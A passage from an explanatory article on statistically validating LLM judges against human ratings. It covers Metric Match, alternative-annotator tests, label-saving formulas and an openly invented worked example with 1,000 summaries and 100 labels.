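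R itself is much harder to calibrate because it describes a whole system. Each calibration case would have to be a system whose outputs people had already scored, and the guarantee would be that at least 90% of accepted systems have an adequate P. That guarantee would require at least 22 accepted systems with no false passes, or 2,200 human-scored summaries at 100 per system. SummEval has only twelve abstractive systems, which is too few. The guarantee would also apply only to systems like those in the calibration set, and a developer's newest system may differ from them.

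### Choosing which outputs people label

A team may only want to know how well the judge's scores correlate with human scores. The usual approach is to have people label a random sample, but a small sample can be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between models to pick a better sample.

1. Have the judge and several other models score every output.
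2. Calculate the average correlation between the judge's scores and each other model's scores over the full set.
3. Draw 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows, and calculate the same average within each.
4. Ask people to label the subset whose average is closest to the full set's.
5. Calculate the judge's correlation with the human scores on that subset.

Agreement between models only guides the choice of sample here, so the human labels can still expose an error that all the models share.

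Unell and colleagues tested the method on 15 sets of human scores from four datasets, including SummEval. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were each used as the judge. Each set had human scores for 300 items, and the method could use 5 to 50 of them. Its average error was 18.7% lower than with random sampling, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. The gain depended on the measure of agreement, ranging from 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha to 26.7% for the intraclass correlation, a related measure of rater consistency.

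Metric Match improves on random selection on average, but only slightly in any one use. When results were averaged over 40 trials, it had a lower error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but in single trials it did so only 53.8% of the time. Unell and colleagues show that the single-trial win rate equals 1 − (average rank)/21, where the rank is the chosen subset's position among the 20 candidates when they are ordered by true error. A win rate of 53.8% therefore means an average rank of about 9.7, compared with 10.5 for a subset picked at random.

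The method works only if subsets that misrepresent agreement between models also tend to misrepresent agreement with people. Unell and colleagues found that the method did worse than random selection when this relationship was weak, and nobody can check the relationship in advance without human scores.

Metric Match was also tested on a decision developers would make, whether a judge's correlation with human judgments is above a deployment threshold of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. It won when it classified a judge correctly and random selection did not. Its win rate was 65.2% when results were averaged over trials and 57.0% in single trials. With Spearman's coefficient and 50 labels, the averaged win rate was only 46.8%, so the method seems most useful when very few labels can be collected.

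### Could the judge replace a human rater?

An LLM judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show whether it is as good as a person, since people also disagree with each other. Ahmed and colleagues used agreement between models to predict whether a model could replace a human rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tests this directly, using labels from at least three people on the same 50 to 100 items.

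The test sets aside one person at a time. For each item, it compares the judge's label and that person's label with the labels from the other people, and records which is closer. The judge beats that person if *a* is significantly higher than *b* − ε, where *a* is the share of items on which the judge's label is at least as close as the person's, and *b* is the share on which the person's is at least as close as the judge's. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge passes if it beats at least half the people, after a correction for running several tests.

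On SummEval, all six LLMs tested failed when the prompt contained no examples and the four dimensions were pooled. Most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. The experts' second-round review may have made them harder to match. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt improved the results considerably. In samples of 100 items, GPT-4o-mini then beat 77% of the experts on average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 59%.

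The test measures how close a judge's scores are to people's labels, not whether the judge ranks outputs as people do. Without examples, Mistral-7B's scores on SummEval had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores, but on 62% of items the model was at least as close to the other experts' scores as the held-out expert was. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but was at least as close on only 48% of items. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven distribution of scores. When most summaries get a 5, a judge can often match people by giving 5s without helping to find the bad summaries.

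In many datasets, different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) handles this by repeatedly resampling the items, drawing several human labels for each, and replacing one of them with the LLM's. The LLM passes if the mixed group's disagreement is reliably less than 10% higher than the all-human group's. For example, if people have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed group's disagreement must be reliably below 0.44, which means an alpha above 0.56.

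LLMs passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of a judge with a dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each pairing, they passed in 47%, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because the best technique was chosen after seeing the results. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people agree too little with each other for the LLM to match them.

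### How many labels can a judge save?

An inaccurate LLM judge can still help estimate a system's average score. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), the LLM scores every output and people score a random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is the LLM's average over all outputs plus the average difference between the human and LLM scores in the sample. Because the sample is random, this corrects for a judge that is consistently too generous or too strict.

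The judge's accuracy determines how many human labels the team needs. Suppose that *n\** labels would give the desired precision without an LLM. With N outputs and a human correlation of P, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number needed with one:

n = N(1 − P²) / (N/n* − P²).

In Kim's example, n* is 200, N is 2,000 and P² is 0.7, so people need to score only 65 outputs. But a P² of 0.7 means a P of 0.84, far above anything ChatGPT achieved within a single system on SummEval. With a P of 0.5, people would need to score 154. Having the LLM score more outputs helps less and less, because the number people must score can never fall below n* × (1 − P²).

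Kim also shows how to divide the human labels when the judge is better at some kinds of output than others. People should score more of the outputs that it predicts poorly. R might help find these outputs, but the possible savings are small. If P² is 0.8 for one group and 0.1 for the other, dividing the labels well saves up to 12.9% of them. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2%. The method also needs an estimate of P² from a pilot study, and a team that overestimates it will collect too few labels.

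*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on this kind of correction. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the most capable models are in this position, since they have no better model to use as a judge. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller.

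For example, suppose a model and its judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model's answer as right whenever it matches the judge's own. Kim's formula gives the largest possible saving as P², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct ones. The table shows how this saving depends on the overlap between the model's errors and the judge's.

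| Overlap between the model's and the judge's errors | Answers marked wrong | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong on the same question | 20% | 44% |
| Unrelated errors | 18% | 39% |
| Error correlation of 0.4 | 11% | 22% |
| Always wrong on the same questions | 0% | 0% |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct. Shared errors reduce the saving further. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, for instance because it has a reference answer.

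### A team with 1,000 outputs and 100 labels

The following example is invented, including the human labels, but the calculations use the published formulas. A team has 1,000 summaries from a new system and wants to know which contain factual errors. It can afford 100 human labels. An LLM judge checks every summary under two prompts, and people then check a random 100.

| Judge's verdicts | All summaries | Checked by people | Errors people found |
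|---|---|---|---|
| No error under either prompt | 720 | 72 | 7 |
| Error under both prompts | 120 | 12 | 10 |
| Error under the first prompt only | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Error under the second prompt only | 80 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 24 |

Before anyone labels anything, the team can calculate that R is 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.55. With a threshold of 0.4, the team would accept the judge's verdicts and end the evaluation. But people found errors in 7 of the 72 summaries that the judge had cleared twice, which suggests that the team would have missed about 70 such summaries in the full set.

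The estimate of P for the first prompt, based on the labels, is 0.54, with an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.66. If the team requires a P of at least 0.5, it still can't tell whether the judge is good enough. Metric Match might make 100 labels as informative as about 150 random ones, but the interval would then be about 0.41 to 0.64, which still extends below 0.5. The method was also tested with no more than 50 labels, and it requires scores from other models.

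Calibrating on agreement helps the team decide which verdicts to accept. Suppose it wants at least 80% of accepted verdicts to match people's, with δ at 0.1. The two prompts agree on 84 of the 100 labelled summaries and are wrong on 9 of those, which gives an upper limit of about 16% on the error rate, so the team can accept the 840 verdicts on which the prompts agree. The first prompt alone is wrong on 16 of the 100, which gives a limit of about 22%, so the team can't accept all of its verdicts. With a target of 90%, the team couldn't accept even the agreed verdicts.

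That leaves 160 disputed summaries, and people have checked only 16 of them. The team could pass the rest to a stronger judge, but δ would then be split between the two judges, so the stronger one would have to agree with people on all 16 to be certified at 80%.

People found errors in 24% of their sample of 100, which gives an estimate of the average error rate with a margin of about 8.4 percentage points either way. Combining their labels with the first prompt's verdicts reduces the margin to 7.2 points, making the estimate as precise as one from about 135 human labels alone. Using both prompts' verdicts makes it as precise as one from about 145, so the second prompt adds about as much precision to this estimate as ten more human labels.

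The alternative annotator test would be a poor use of this budget of 100 labels. It needs three people to label each summary, so the budget would cover only 33 summaries, fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. A judge as good as a person could easily fail the test with so few summaries.

If the team later finds money for more labels, the agreement check can help them choose which summaries to label. People found errors in 7 of the 16 disputed summaries they read (44%), compared with 7 of the 72 that both prompts had cleared (10%). With only 16 disputed summaries, the true error rate among them could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, but even 20% is higher than the rate found among the cleared ones. The check is also useful before any labeling starts. If R had been 0.1, at least one of the prompts would probably have been a poor judge, and the team could have rewritten the prompts or changed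 the model before paying anyone.
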